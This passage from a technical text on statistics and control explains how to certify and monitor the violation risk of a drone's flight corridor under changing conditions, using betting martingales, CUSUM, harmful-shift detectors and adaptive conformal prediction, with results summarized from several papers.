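The number of scenarios is also far below what their theorem requires. At a risk level of 10% and β = 10^-6, the theorem requires 19,497 scenarios, because the program has 961 free variables. The support rank suggests that far fewer would be enough. The residuals are added to two predicted outputs at each step, so at most 40 combinations of the variables matter over the horizon of 20 steps, and two for the next step. With 40 in place of 961, the same formula gives 1,077 scenarios. For the next step alone, the averaged bound comes close to explaining the experimental result. The 25 draws contain about 20 different residuals, so the bound is about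 2/21, just under 10%.

That calculation still assumes that the next residual resembles those in the buffer. When the noise increased and when the wind set in, the controller performed worse until new residuals had replaced the old ones. Replacing every residual in a buffer of 50 takes 50 steps. The two-tank system stored only every third residual in a buffer of 40, so replacing them all takes 120 steps. A smaller buffer would adapt faster, but it would contain fewer different errors and so protect the planner less well while conditions were steady.

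## Keeping a certificate until monitoring data speak against it

A frozen controller has no optimization problem to re-solve at each step. The drone's operators have a single corridor, certified at 5% from 326 flights, and every later flight shows whether the drone stayed inside it. The operators can keep the certificate until these observations suggest it no longer holds, then renew it.

This approach is attractive because many environments are stable most of the time and change at a few moments, such as a move to a new site or the first storm of autumn. Assuming a drift rate of 10^-4 roughly doubles the risk level that the operators can certify from 689 flights, even in calm months. An operator who notices the changes can keep a certificate at the lower risk level between them, without estimating a drift rate. The monitoring data come from normal operation and are direct evidence about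 the certified quantity, the probability of leaving the corridor.

### Why an ordinary test fails when repeated

Suppose the operators use a standard significance test with a 1% chance of a false alarm. If they apply it to each month's flights separately and the risk stays at exactly 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years is 1 − 0.99^60, or 45%. Testing the whole record after every flight reuses old data, so the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly, but it still approaches 100%. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that the fluctuations of an average, measured in standard errors, eventually exceed any fixed limit.

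Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. They computed the usual lower confidence bound on that probability, with an allowed error rate of 10%. The error rate stayed within 10% when they checked the bound once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they checked it repeatedly as data arrived, up to 1,000 tosses, the share of runs with at least one error soon exceeded 10%.

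One can repair the test by dividing the allowed error among all future checks, for example in proportion to 1/i² for check number i. This is valid but more conservative than necessary, because errors in checks on overlapping data tend to coincide, and the correction treats them as if they never did.

### Testing by betting

A sequential test remains valid however often the operators look at it. They can build one by betting against the certificate. Let X_t be 1 if flight t leaves the corridor and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each flight by

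1 + λ(X_t − ε).

λ sets the size of the bet. It must lie between 0 and 1/ε so that the wealth can't become negative. It may depend on earlier flights but not on the next one. With ε = 5% and λ = 1.05, a violation doubles the wealth and a flight inside the corridor reduces it by 5.3%. The alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 1,000 for α = 0.001.

If the violation probability never exceeds ε, the probability that the alarm ever sounds is at most α. The proof is short.

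1. Given everything so far, the expected value of the next factor is 1 + λ(V_t − ε). This is at most 1 when V_t ≤ ε, so no bet has a positive expected gain. Mathematicians call such a wealth process a nonnegative supermartingale.
2. Let the bettor stop at the first moment when the wealth reaches 1/α, and keep the money. Stopping can't turn a series of unfavourable bets into a favourable one, so the expected wealth after n flights is still at most 1.
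3. If the alarm has sounded by flight n, the bettor holds at least 1/α. Otherwise the bettor holds at least 0. The expected wealth is therefore at least (1/α) × P(alarm by flight n).
4. Together these give P(alarm by flight n) ≤ α. Since n was arbitrary, the bound holds for a deployment of any length.

This is Ville's inequality, from 1939. It requires neither independent flights nor a fixed distribution. The gusts may change daily and depend on earlier gusts, as long as the risk stays at or below ε. An alarm may also expose a certificate that was false from the start because of an unlucky draw of scenarios, and that is just as useful to know. (The chance α of a false alarm comes on top of β in the overall confidence budget.)

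### How long an alarm takes

Suppose the risk has risen to p. The logarithm of the wealth then grows on average by

p ln(1 + λ(1 − ε)) + (1 − p) ln(1 − λε)

per flight. The best bet is λ = (p − ε)/(ε(1 − ε)), which makes the two factors p/ε and (1 − p)/(1 − ε). The average growth is then

KL(p, ε) = p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly evidence against ε accumulates when the violation probability is p. The logarithm starts at 0 and must reach ln(1/α) to raise the alarm, which takes about ln(1/α)/KL(p, ε) flights.

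For a rise from 5% to 10%, KL is 0.0207, and dividing ln(1,000) = 6.91 by it gives 334 flights. The final bet can raise the wealth to at most 2,000, so the exact expected delay is between 334 and 368 flights. The table shows how strongly the delay depends on the new risk, using the best λ for each row.

| Risk after the change | Flights until the alarm | Violations among them |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 6,963 | 418 |
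| 7.5% | 1,203 | 90 |
| 10% | 334 | 33 |
| 20% | 49 | 10 |
| 50% | 8 | 4 |

A certificate with a smaller ε takes longer to refute. Detecting a rise in risk from 1% to 2% takes about 1,765 flights, more than five times as many as detecting a rise from 5% to 10%. But the number of violations needed is similar, 35 compared with 33. When violations are rare, they provide nearly all the evidence. Detecting a doubled risk then takes about 36 violations however small ε is, and half of those would have happened without the change.

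The main weakness of monitoring violations is that they must occur before the alarm can sound. If leaving the corridor means hitting a wall, nobody will accept 33 collisions before an alarm. The method suits constraints that a system can occasionally break with little harm, such as room temperature limits. It also works if operators leave free space beyond the corridor's edges, so that a violation is only a warning.

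The operators also have to choose λ without knowing p. A bet tuned to 10% loses money on average whenever the true risk is below 7.2%, so they can't rely on it to detect a rise to 6%. They can divide the initial wealth among several values of λ and add up the results, which preserves Ville's inequality. Using four values, one of them tuned to 10%, adds at most about 67 flights to the delay of 334.

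### Quiet periods and CUSUM

The calculation above starts the bet at the moment of the change, but in practice the bettor has been losing money since deployment began. These losses are large for scenario certificates because the true risk is usually far below the certified level. With 326 flights, the true risk averages 0.6%. At that risk, with λ = 1.05, the wealth typically falls below 10^-21 after 1,000 flights. If the risk then jumps to 10%, recovering the losses and bringing the wealth to 1,000 takes about 2,700 more flights.

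A bet with constant λ in effect tests the average risk since the start. Its expected growth factor over t flights is at most exp(λ Σ(V_i − ε)), because 1 + x ≤ e^x, and this bound stays at or below 1 until the average of V_1, …, V_t exceeds ε. Ville's inequality therefore limits the probability of an alarm until then, even if the latest flights are dangerous. In the example, the average passes 5% only 880 flights after the jump.

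The CUSUM procedure, short for cumulative sum, prevents old losses from piling up. It replaces the wealth by

W_t = max(W_(t−1), 1) × (1 + λ(X_t − ε)).

Whenever the statistic falls below 1, the next bet starts from 1 again. The delay after a jump to 10% is then at most about 334 flights, however long the quiet period was.

The restarts weaken the guarantee. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) gives a proof that covers CUSUM and many related procedures. In the proof, a new bettor with a wealth of 1 joins before every flight. If the alarm sounds at flight τ, τ bettors have joined. None of them had an expected gain, so their expected total wealth is at most the expected value of τ. The CUSUM statistic is the wealth of the richest bettor, so it can't exceed the total, and at the alarm it is at least 1/α. The expected time to a false alarm, known as the average run length, is therefore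 at least 1/α flights.

For α = 0.001, the CUSUM runs for at least 1,000 flights on average before a false alarm, whereas the single bet has a 99.9% chance of never giving one. Raising the CUSUM threshold to 100,000 increases the guaranteed average run length to 100,000 flights and the delay to about 557.

Shin and colleagues also describe a compromise in which the successive bettors start with shrinking amounts that add up to at most 1. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below α, but the delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. The table compares the three schemes for a jump from 0.6% to 10% after 1,000 flights, with a starting amount of 1/(j(j + 1)) for the bettor who joins before flight j.

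| Scheme | Guarantee for α = 0.001 | Flights until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One bet from the start | At most a 0.1% chance of ever giving a false alarm | 2,735 |
| New bettors with shrinking amounts | At most a 0.1% chance of ever giving a false alarm | 1,003 |
| CUSUM | At least 1,000 flights on average to a false alarm | 334 |

For a long deployment, CUSUM is usually the better choice. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary renewal, while a delay of thousands of flights makes the monitor nearly useless. The threshold 1/α is conservative. If engineers know the risk before and after the change, they can lower the threshold until the average run length is exactly 1/α. CUSUM then has the smallest worst-case average delay of any procedure with that run length.

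Shin and colleagues use the term e-detector for any statistic that meets the conditions of their proof. An e-detector doesn't require a model of the data's distribution. They applied one to the point differences in the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball games from 2010 to 2018, looking for a rise in the mean from −1 or less to more than 1. They assumed only that no difference exceeded 80 points. They set the detector to run for an average of at least 1,000 games before a false alarm, and it raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

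### Harmful and harmless shifts

Betting on violations does not detect changes that leave the risk below ε. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that monitors of prediction models should likewise raise an alarm only for harmful shifts, meaning those that raise a chosen measure of error by more than a set tolerance. Their method computes an upper bound on the error before deployment and a lower bound on the error since deployment. The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, and the alarm sounds when it exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance.

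They trained a small network on clean images of handwritten digits and then fed it damaged ones in batches of 50, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Blurred and scribbled-over digits did not consistently trigger the alarm. Digits moved sideways within the image did, although they arguably look the least damaged to a human. When photographs were covered in artificial fog, only the densest of three fog levels consistently caused harm. An engineer judging severity by eye could have got both cases wrong.

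The alternative is to raise an alarm at any change in distribution. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, do this with conformal test martingales. Their method gives each observation a score, such as the prediction error, and ranks it among all scores so far. It scales the ranks to between 0 and 1, breaking ties at random. If the data are exchangeable, the scaled ranks are independent and uniform. A bettor can bet against this, with the same wealth threshold and CUSUM restarts.

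They used the method to decide when to retrain a model that predicts wine quality. After training and calibrating on white wines, they switched the incoming data to reds. With a wealth threshold of 100, the median delay before an alarm was 55 to 156 wines for the signed prediction error, depending on the model, and 88 to 720 for its absolute value. The quickest alarm, after 29 wines, came from a score that measured only how far a wine's chemistry was from that of the training wines.

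Vovk and colleagues propose retraining either whenever the alarm sounds or on a planned date that an alarm can bring forward. The first scheme makes retraining times unpredictable even when nothing has changed. With a target of a million observations between false alarms, half of the simulated intervals were shorter than 320,000 observations or longer than 1.56 million. To decide which data are still usable after an alarm, Vovk and colleagues suggest running the test backwards from the latest observation until it detects a change. For the drone, a new certificate as strong as the old one needs 326 flights made after the change, and the operators have no valid certificate until those flights are complete.

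In simulations, Podkopaev and Ramdas found two problems with conformal tests. Under slow drift, the wealth behaved much the same whether the drift was harmful or harmless. When a harmful shift was present from the first observation, the wealth did not grow, because the new data were exchangeable with each other. If the drone moves to a windier site straight after certification, a conformal test that starts there has no calm flights for comparison. A bet on violations avoids this problem because it compares the violation rate with 5%.

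In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) try to combine the speed of conformal tests with tolerance for harmless shifts. Their monitor runs two tests, one on the inputs alone and one on the prediction errors. When the first detects a change, the monitor estimates how much more or less common each kind of input has become and reweights the old data to match. The second test continues with the reweighted data and raises an alarm only if the errors still look wrong. If both tests detect a change, the inputs have probably shifted too far for reweighting to correct. If only the second does, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

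In one experiment with data on medical spending, the mix of patients changed after 500 of 3,000 observations. The change was harmless, and the share of outcomes inside the model's prediction intervals rose. An ordinary conformal test still raised an alarm, while WATCH adapted, produced narrower intervals and did not raise one.

Prinster and colleagues also measured the detection delay after harmful changes. They compared WATCH with the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, first as single tests with a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm, then as restarting procedures with an average run length of 20,000.

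| Data | WATCH, single test | Podkopaev and Ramdas, single test | WATCH, restarting | Podkopaev and Ramdas, restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The conformal tests were more than three times as fast when run without restarts. Restarts removed most of that advantage, and all of it on the bike data. The columns with restarts are the relevant ones for a monitor meant to run for years. WATCH still needs much less computation, because the rival procedure's total running time grows with the square of the number of observations.

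The guarantee for WATCH assumes that the estimated weights are exactly right, so a poor estimate can cause an alarm by itself. The main theorem in versions 1 to 4 of the paper contained an error. Prinster and colleagues have since published a counterexample with three observations and added the missing condition, that each new observation may depend on which values came before but not on their order. They state that the condition holds in the setting of their experiments, so the error does not affect those results.

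### Violations, margins and inputs

The drone's log contains more than a yes or no for each flight. The tracking error shows how close the drone came to the edge, and an anemometer measures the wind before it affects the drone. These signals can trigger an alarm earlier.

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve centred on the path, and stronger gusts widen it until the risk doubles. A bettor who sees the full errors and knows the original and widened curves gains the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them on each flight. The delays for α = 0.001 are as follows.

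| Rise in risk | Flights, monitoring violations | Flights, monitoring errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 334 | about 200 |
| 1% to 2% | 1,765 | about 620 |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | about 179,000 | about 3,300 |

Margins thus help most where violations are rarest, which is also where it is least acceptable for operators to wait for one. But this advantage depends on the shape of the error distribution. If the rare violations come from a failing position sensor and not from gusts, ordinary errors don't help predict them. The errors can also spread out in the middle of the corridor while the edges remain as safe as before, which causes a false alarm.

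In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a margin monitor on learned controllers. A barrier certificate is a different kind of guarantee from a scenario certificate. It is a function B of the system's state that is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe region, and doesn't increase on average from one step to the next. By Ville's inequality, a system that starts in state x leaves the safe region with probability at most B(x). If engineers fit B to data, the third condition may be false, or may become false when the environment changes. The monitor bets against this condition by multiplying its wealth by 1 + λ(B_new − B_old) at every step. It chooses λ from recent changes in B, and sets it to zero when B has been falling.

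The most realistic test used a robot arm whose controller takes images and verbal instructions. Cao and colleagues introduced faults such as a rotated motion command or a constant push on the hand, and stopped the arm at each alarm. Across 180 faulty runs, this reduced the share in which the arm left its permitted workspace from 46% to 11%. In some runs the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had gathered enough evidence to raise an alarm. The monitor raised no alarms in the runs without faults. Stopping the arm protects its surroundings but did not help it complete its task, which it did in only about 6% of the faulty runs with or without the stops.

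This result came from lowering the alarm threshold early in each run, which raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With a constant threshold, the arm left the workspace in 22% of runs, twice as many as with the lowered threshold.

In another of their examples, a disturbance added to a simulated system made its barrier certificate invalid. The monitor raised an alarm in 47% of a million runs, but the system did not leave the safe region in any of them. The alarms correctly indicated that the certificate was invalid, but stopping the system at each of these early alarms would not have made it safer.

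Input monitors are even less directly related to the constraint. The chemistry score for wines gave the fastest alarm, but it would have done so even if the model had predicted red wines just as well. For the drone, it would be sensible to look more closely when wind readings shift, run new test flights when margins shrink, and withdraw the certificate only on evidence about the corridor itself.

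### What silence proves

Ville's inequality limits false alarms but not missed ones. Suppose the risk rises to 10% and a new bet starts at that moment. Its wealth will be 1,000 or more after 100 flights only if at least 17 of them left the corridor, and the chance of that is about 2%. Cao and colleagues likewise warn that a low alarm rate does not prove a certificate valid.

To show that the risk is low, the operators have to bet in the opposite direction, against the claim that V is 5% or more. If they stake everything on each flight staying inside the corridor, every success multiplies their wealth by 1/0.95, and 135 successes in a row bring it to 1,000. A single violation would leave them with nothing, so in practice they would bet less. Making the same bet against every possible risk level, and keeping the levels that have not been rejected, gives a confidence sequence, which is a series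 of bounds that hold simultaneously with confidence 1 − α. The operators can therefore read off the bounds at any time.

The 135 flights show that the risk is below 5% only if the risk is constant. If it can drift, older flights count for less, as in a sliding window. At a drift rate of Δ = 10^-4, a single check at a time fixed in advance requires 162 flights without a violation for the same 99.9% confidence. Above a drift rate of about 1.8 × 10^-4, no record is long enough, because too few flights are recent enough to count. Confirming a certificate through monitoring therefore requires an assumption about drift, while refuting one does not.

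Even when the risk varies freely, a confidence sequence can bound its average since the start. Podkopaev and Ramdas use this bound for drifting data, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tests an average over all steps so far. This average can differ greatly from the current risk. After 1,000 flights at a risk of 0.6% and 100 at 10%, it is still below 1.5%.

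A monitoring record also cannot cover a sudden change that happens after its last entry. Operators who attach a heavier payload should therefore treat the certificate as void immediately, without waiting for the monitor to record a violation.

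## Promising a long-run violation frequency instead of a probability

Without a limit on drift, nobody can bound the probability that the next flight leaves the corridor, as Helmbold and Long show with an adversary who tosses a coin before each trial. But the drone's operators, unlike a yes-or-no predictor, can change the width of the corridor. They can widen it when too many recent flights have left it and narrow it when too few have. This feedback can hold the long-run violation frequency near 5% whatever the gusts do, and it doesn't need a drift rate, a forecast or a quiet period between changes.

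The approach is most attractive after a sudden change, when drift bounds and monitors help least. A feedback rule starts to correct after the first violation, without waiting for a new certificate. However, the operators can no longer make any claim about the next flight. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker because it covers only the average over the stream of data.

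### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, turned this idea into a rule with a single moving number, the level α_t. Before flight t, the operators set the corridor so that it would have contained a share 1 − α_t of the recent flights. Afterwards they update the level:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the flight left the corridor and 0 if it didn't, α is the target frequency and γ is the step size. With α = 5% and γ = 0.005, a violation lowers the level by 0.475 percentage points and a quiet flight raises it by 0.025. One violation therefore cancels 19 quiet flights, which is the ratio that a 5% frequency requires. If the corridor comes from the last 200 flights, each violation moves its limit outwards by about one recorded error, and 20 quiet flights move it back.

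The proof that the average comes out right is short.

1. When the level is below 0, the rule sets an unlimited corridor. No flight can leave it, so the level rises again. One violation lowers the level by less than γ, so the level never falls below −γ.
2. When the level is above 1, the corridor is empty and every flight violates it. By the same argument, the level never exceeds 1 + γ.
3. Add up the T updates. All the intermediate levels cancel, which leaves α_{T+1} = α₁ + γ Σ(α − err_t). Rearranged, the average error minus α equals (α₁ − α_{T+1})/(γT).
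4. Since α_{T+1} lies between −γ and 1 + γ, the average error differs from α by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

For α₁ = α = 0.05, γ = 0.005 and 10,000 flights, the gap is at most 0.955/50, or about 0.019.

This proof uses no probability model. The gusts are just a list of numbers, and the bound holds for every list, including one that an adversary writes while watching the corridor. The result therefore gives no information about the probability that any particular flight stays inside.

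Most of the 1.9 percentage points allow for too few violations, which is harmless. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, bound the two directions separately. The violation frequency can exceed 5% by at most (α₁ + γ)/(γT), which is 0.11 points here, so the number of violations never exceeds 5% of the flights by more than 11, however long the deployment lasts.

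The rule also raises the violation frequency when it falls below the target. In a calm season, it narrows the corridor until the drone leaves it about once in 20 flights. Operators who don't want this can cap the level, for example at 5%. A cap can only lower the level, so the same sum still gives the limit of 11 excess violations.

Gibbs and Candès argue that the bound is close to the best possible early on. In a simplified version without noise, where the starting level is α₁ and the right level is a constant α*, the average gap approaches |α₁ − α*|/(γT). A tighter bound requires knowing that α₁ is close to α*.

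### An action that is always safe

A statistician can always carry out step 1 of the proof by predicting "any value at all", but a drone flying among buildings can't have an unlimited corridor. The obvious substitute is to cancel the flight. A cancelled flight can't violate anything, so it counts as a flight without a violation, and after a violation at level zero, 19 cancellations bring the level back to zero.

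The bound then applies to all flight slots, including cancelled ones. In bad enough conditions, the drone could fly in one slot out of 20 and leave the corridor every time it flew, and the violation frequency would still be 5%. But if the operators did not count cancellations, the level would never recover and the drone would stay on the ground.

Dixit and colleagues use a physical limit instead. A moving obstacle can accelerate only so much in one time step, which gives a worst-case prediction error R_max, and a region of that size is as safe as an infinite one. In practice they also keep the level between 0 and 1. Capping it at 1 is harmless. But a negative level has to be brought back up to 0 by later steps without violations, and resetting it to 0 skips those steps, so a hostile environment could push the violation frequency above the target.

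The rule also needs feedback after each step on whether the constraint held. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies streams in which the method must query outcomes to observe them. Its reported coverage counts rounds spent on queries as misses.

### Choosing the step size

In their main example, Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of stock prices with a standard model, refitted to the last 1,250 trading days. They targeted a miss rate of 10%, set γ = 0.005, and measured coverage over two-year periods. A version with a fixed level missed this target badly for some stocks, such as Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version's coverage stayed within the range expected if misses were independent, each with probability 10%. They show four stocks on which the fixed version clearly failed, but report that the adaptive version did well on all 12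 they examined.

A larger γ follows changes faster but makes the corridor swing more. Their theory suggests a γ proportional to the square root of how far the right level moves per step. The drift rate therefore matters for tuning γ, although the long-run guarantee doesn't depend on it.

*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2022) avoids choosing a step size by running several in parallel. After each outcome, the method works out which level would just have covered it and penalizes each candidate by its level's distance from that one. With a 5% target, the penalty per unit of distance is 19 times larger for a level that was too high, which makes the corridor too narrow, than for one that was too low. The method picks a candidate at random, in proportion to a weight that shrinks exponentially as its penalties add up. At every step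 it also redistributes a small share of the total weight equally among the candidates, so one that did poorly in calm weather can recover quickly in a storm.

An earlier method by Zaffran and colleagues also combines several step sizes but weights old and new losses about equally. It can settle on the best step size if the drift is steady, but it may react slowly to a sudden change after a long calm. Gibbs and Candès instead control coverage over every stretch of a given length. According to *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026), such local control introduces a bias in the long-run coverage. The same paper describes how Bhatnagar and colleagues (2023) built the feedback update into a strongly adaptive method, which is designed to perform nearly as well as the best fixed choice on every stretch of time, long or short.

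### Letting the steps shrink

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, adjust the limit itself instead of a level. If the corridor extends q_t to each side of the path, the update is

q_{t+1} = q_t + η_t(err_t − α).

With a constant step of η = 10 cm, a violation widens the corridor by 9.5 cm on each side, and a flight without a violation narrows it by 0.5 cm. If no error exceeds B = 5 m, the telescoping argument bounds the gap by (B + η)/(ηT), which is about 0.5 percentage points after T = 10,000 flights.

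With a constant step, the corridor never settles, even in constant weather. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that on independent data from one distribution, the instantaneous coverage returns to 0 and to 1 infinitely often. The drone would need around 50 violations in a row to reach full coverage, so the operators will never see that extreme. Ordinary fluctuations matter more. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30 cm, the correct half-width is 59 cm. To first order, q_t varies around it with a standard deviation of about 8 cm, so the violation probability mostly stays between 2.6% and 9%.

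Shrinking steps remove these swings. If η_t is proportional to t^(−0.6), the half-width converges to the right value on such data, and for arbitrary data the gap is at most (B + η₁)/(η_T T). This much weaker bound allows a gap of 5 percentage points after 10,000 flights, even with a first step of 5 m. By then the step has shrunk to 2 cm, so if the errors suddenly doubled in size, widening the corridor to match would take more than 30 violations, compared with about 7 for the constant step.

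Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore also prove a bound for steps that can increase again. Operators could let the steps shrink in quiet periods and reset them when a monitor raises an alarm. The gap still vanishes in the long run if the resets are rare enough and the steps don't shrink too fast in between.

In a test on Australian electricity demand with a 90% coverage target, a shrinking step size and a constant step size of 0.05 gave indistinguishable long-run coverage. At individual times, however, coverage stayed close to 90% with the shrinking step size and oscillated with the constant one. Over windows of 1,000 steps, the constant version looked better because it follows every unlucky run with an overly wide interval.

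Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, explain how tightly a rule can control the average before this overcorrection sets in. A perfect corridor, with a violation probability of exactly 5% on every flight, would produce 500 violations on average in 10,000 independent flights, with a standard deviation of 22. The adaptive rule allows at most 511. It can only guarantee this by making the corridor too wide after chance violations and too narrow after quiet runs.

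Suppose the operators require a gap of at most κT^(−β) on every possible sequence. Gui and colleagues add up how far the coverage at each step departs from its target when the data do come from one distribution. For β up to 1/2, some algorithm meets the requirement with a total departure of order √T, the same as ordinary conformal prediction. Beyond 1/2, every algorithm that meets it has a total of at least order T^β. Their algorithm reaches these rates by running ordinary conformal prediction and overriding it only when the running count is about to break the limit. The shrinking-step rule has a larger total than necessary, of order T^((1+β)/2). Drone operators who can accept a gap of 2/√T, which is 2 percentage points after 10,000 flights, can therefore have the guarantee with a total departure of the same order as ordinary conformal prediction's.

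### Planning around moving obstacles

Dixit and colleagues built the adaptive rule into a predictive controller. At each step, the controller predicts an obstacle's next positions, surrounds each with a region whose size the rule adjusts, and plans a path that avoids them all. A prediction made several steps ahead can't be checked until that time comes, so the rule adjusts the regions for later steps using delayed errors. Their theorem covers only the next step and assumes that the planner always finds a path.

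They simulated a drone dodging a thrown frisbee, with 1,000 throws for each target. They compared the method with two others: one that uses an extended Kalman filter to approximate the prediction error with a bell curve, and one that is distributionally robust.

| Target miss rate | Method | Throws with a feasible plan | Frisbee avoided, if feasible | Average closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
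| 2.5% | Adaptive | 83.8% | 99.2% | 2.91 |
| 2.5% | Distributionally robust | 87.4% | 100% | 14.2 |
| 2.5% | Kalman filter | 97.1% | 100% | 5.27 |
| 5% | Adaptive | 80.9% | 100% | 2.74 |
| 5% | Distributionally robust | 90.3% | 100% | 4.97 |
| 5% | Kalman filter | 97.6% | 100% | 4.25 |

Dixit and colleagues emphasise the smaller distance, meaning the drone made less of a detour. But the adaptive planner failed to find a path in 16% to 19% of throws, which they attribute to sudden jumps in the size of the regions when the step size is too large. The theorem doesn't apply to those throws, and the Kalman filter did better on both feasibility and safety.

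A dodge is also too short for a long-run average to mean much. The planner updates 20 times a second, so a three-second throw would give it 60 steps. With γ = 0.005 and a target of 2.5%, the bound would then allow a miss rate of 12.5%.

### Adjusting the decision directly

Large regions can make a robot stop for a badly predicted pedestrian who is nowhere near its path. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, therefore apply the feedback to the decision itself. A number λ sets how boldly the controller acts, and after each step

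λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ε − ℓ_t),

where ℓ_t is the loss just suffered, between 0 and 1, and ε is the permitted average. The loss can measure how serious a violation was, not just whether it occurred.

This version needs a weaker safe action. A robot may be unable to get out of danger in one step, so Lekeufack and colleagues require only that the controller be "eventually safe". There must be a setting λ_safe such that, if λ stays at or below it for K steps, the average loss over those steps is at most ε. The proof needs this for any K consecutive steps, whatever the robot did before. Then λ can't fall below λ_safe − Kη, and telescoping gives

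average loss ≤ ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K)/T.

If boldness runs from 0 (safe) to 1, with λ₁ = 1, η = 0.1 and K = 5, the excess is at most 0.15 percentage points over 10,000 steps. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) applies the same condition and bound to groups of robots.

The main test used a recorded video of a crowded campus crossing. A simulated robot had to cross while keeping an average distance of at least 2 m from the nearest person, and the rule adjusted how much weight its planner gave to avoiding people. With three of four step sizes, the robot crossed without a collision in 16 to 17 seconds. A planner with adaptive prediction regions took 25 to 27 seconds and collided at all three step sizes tried. Its regions sometimes grew too slowly and sometimes grew so large that the robot stood still and pedestrians walked into it.

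With the fourth and smallest step size, the robot collided under the new method too, even though its average distance of 3.3 m comfortably met the target. The test covers only one video with one start and one goal.

In another simulation, a robot picked items from a conveyor belt, and faster belts caused more failed grasps. Over 1,000 runs of 2,000 steps, the rule kept the failure rate within its 5% limit and performed as well as an oracle that knew the right speed. In a third simulation, of stock trading, the rule kept to an annual loss limit of 25% even when the return forecasts were slightly worse than useless, though it can't guarantee a profit. The belt and the market followed fixed distributions, so neither simulation tests the rule under drift.

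### Carrying the feedback over to scenario programs

The same feedback can adjust a scenario program, because conformal prediction and the scenario approach are closely related. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025) prove the link in both directions in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*.

They start from a scenario program and score each disturbance by the value of its constraint, which shows how close the disturbance comes to violating it. If the program always has exactly d support constraints, the disturbances for which the design satisfies the constraint form the conformal prediction set at level d/(N + 1). The conformal guarantee then becomes the familiar bound on the average violation probability.

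The argument in the other direction starts from the one-variable program behind a conformal limit. If the program discards the r highest scores, its average violation probability is exactly (r + 1)/(N + 1). Scenario theory also gives the full distribution of the violation probability V for this program, which yields a certificate with confidence 1 − β that the basic conformal guarantee lacks.

The link turns the moving level α_t into r, the number of discarded scenarios. With 199 recorded flights, r + 1 is 200α_t, rounded down. At a level of 5%, the operators discard nine flights. A violation lowers the level to 4.525%, so they discard eight. If the level falls below 0.5%, even keeping every flight isn't enough, and they need the safe action.

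O'Sullivan and colleagues leave adaptive updates for scenario programs to future work, but the frequency bound applies to them directly. The telescoping argument requires only a safe action when the level drops below zero, not convexity or a count of support constraints. The confidence 1 − β no longer holds, because the binomial bound requires fixing r before seeing the data, and here r depends on earlier violations. O'Sullivan and colleagues criticize an earlier attempt to connect the two theories for choosing r after seeing the samples.

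Calafiore's rule for splitting a risk budget also carries over. He certifies several limits from one sample and adds up their risk levels and confidence parameters, without assuming that the limits fail independently. Frequencies add up too, since the share of flights that break any limit is at most the sum of the shares that break each one. The operators can therefore run one feedback loop for the left edge of the corridor and another for the right, each with a target of 2.5%. This lets the corridor shift sideways when a steady crosswind sets in. With γ = 0.005, the total violation frequency over 10,000 flights is at most 5.12%.

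## Can the drift rate be learned from the data?

Every certificate for the next flight under drift has needed a drift rate that the operators assume rather than measure. They can use a log of thousands of flights to choose a good window and, with enough flights per day, to estimate past drift, but they can't derive the next change from it.

### Choosing a window without the drift rate

The algorithm of Mazzetto and Upfal never estimates the drift. It only tests whether a longer window would help:

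1. Start with r = 1.
2. For each possible design, compute the share of violations among the last r samples and among the last 2r. Find the design for which the two shares differ most.
3. If they differ by at most 4S(r, δ), double r and repeat.
4. Otherwise, or if the record is shorter than 2r, stop and return r.

S(r, δ) bounds the statistical error for all the windows 1, 2, 4, … at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The formula is

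S(r, δ) = [C₁ + C₂√(2 ln(π²/(6δ))) + C₂√(2 ln(log₂ r + 10))] / √r,

where C₁ grows with the complexity of the family of designs and C₂ is a constant. The last term in the brackets pays for checking many windows, and it hardly grows with r.

The proof follows the sum of 21S(r, δ) and the drift error, here relative to the latest distribution.

- Suppose the shares agree within 4S(r, δ). Allowing for the statistical error of both, the true averages differ by at most 4S(r, δ) + S(r, δ) + S(2r, δ), or about 5.7S(r, δ). Doubling the window raises the drift error by no more than this and lowers 21S(r, δ) by roughly 6S(r, δ), so the sum does not grow.
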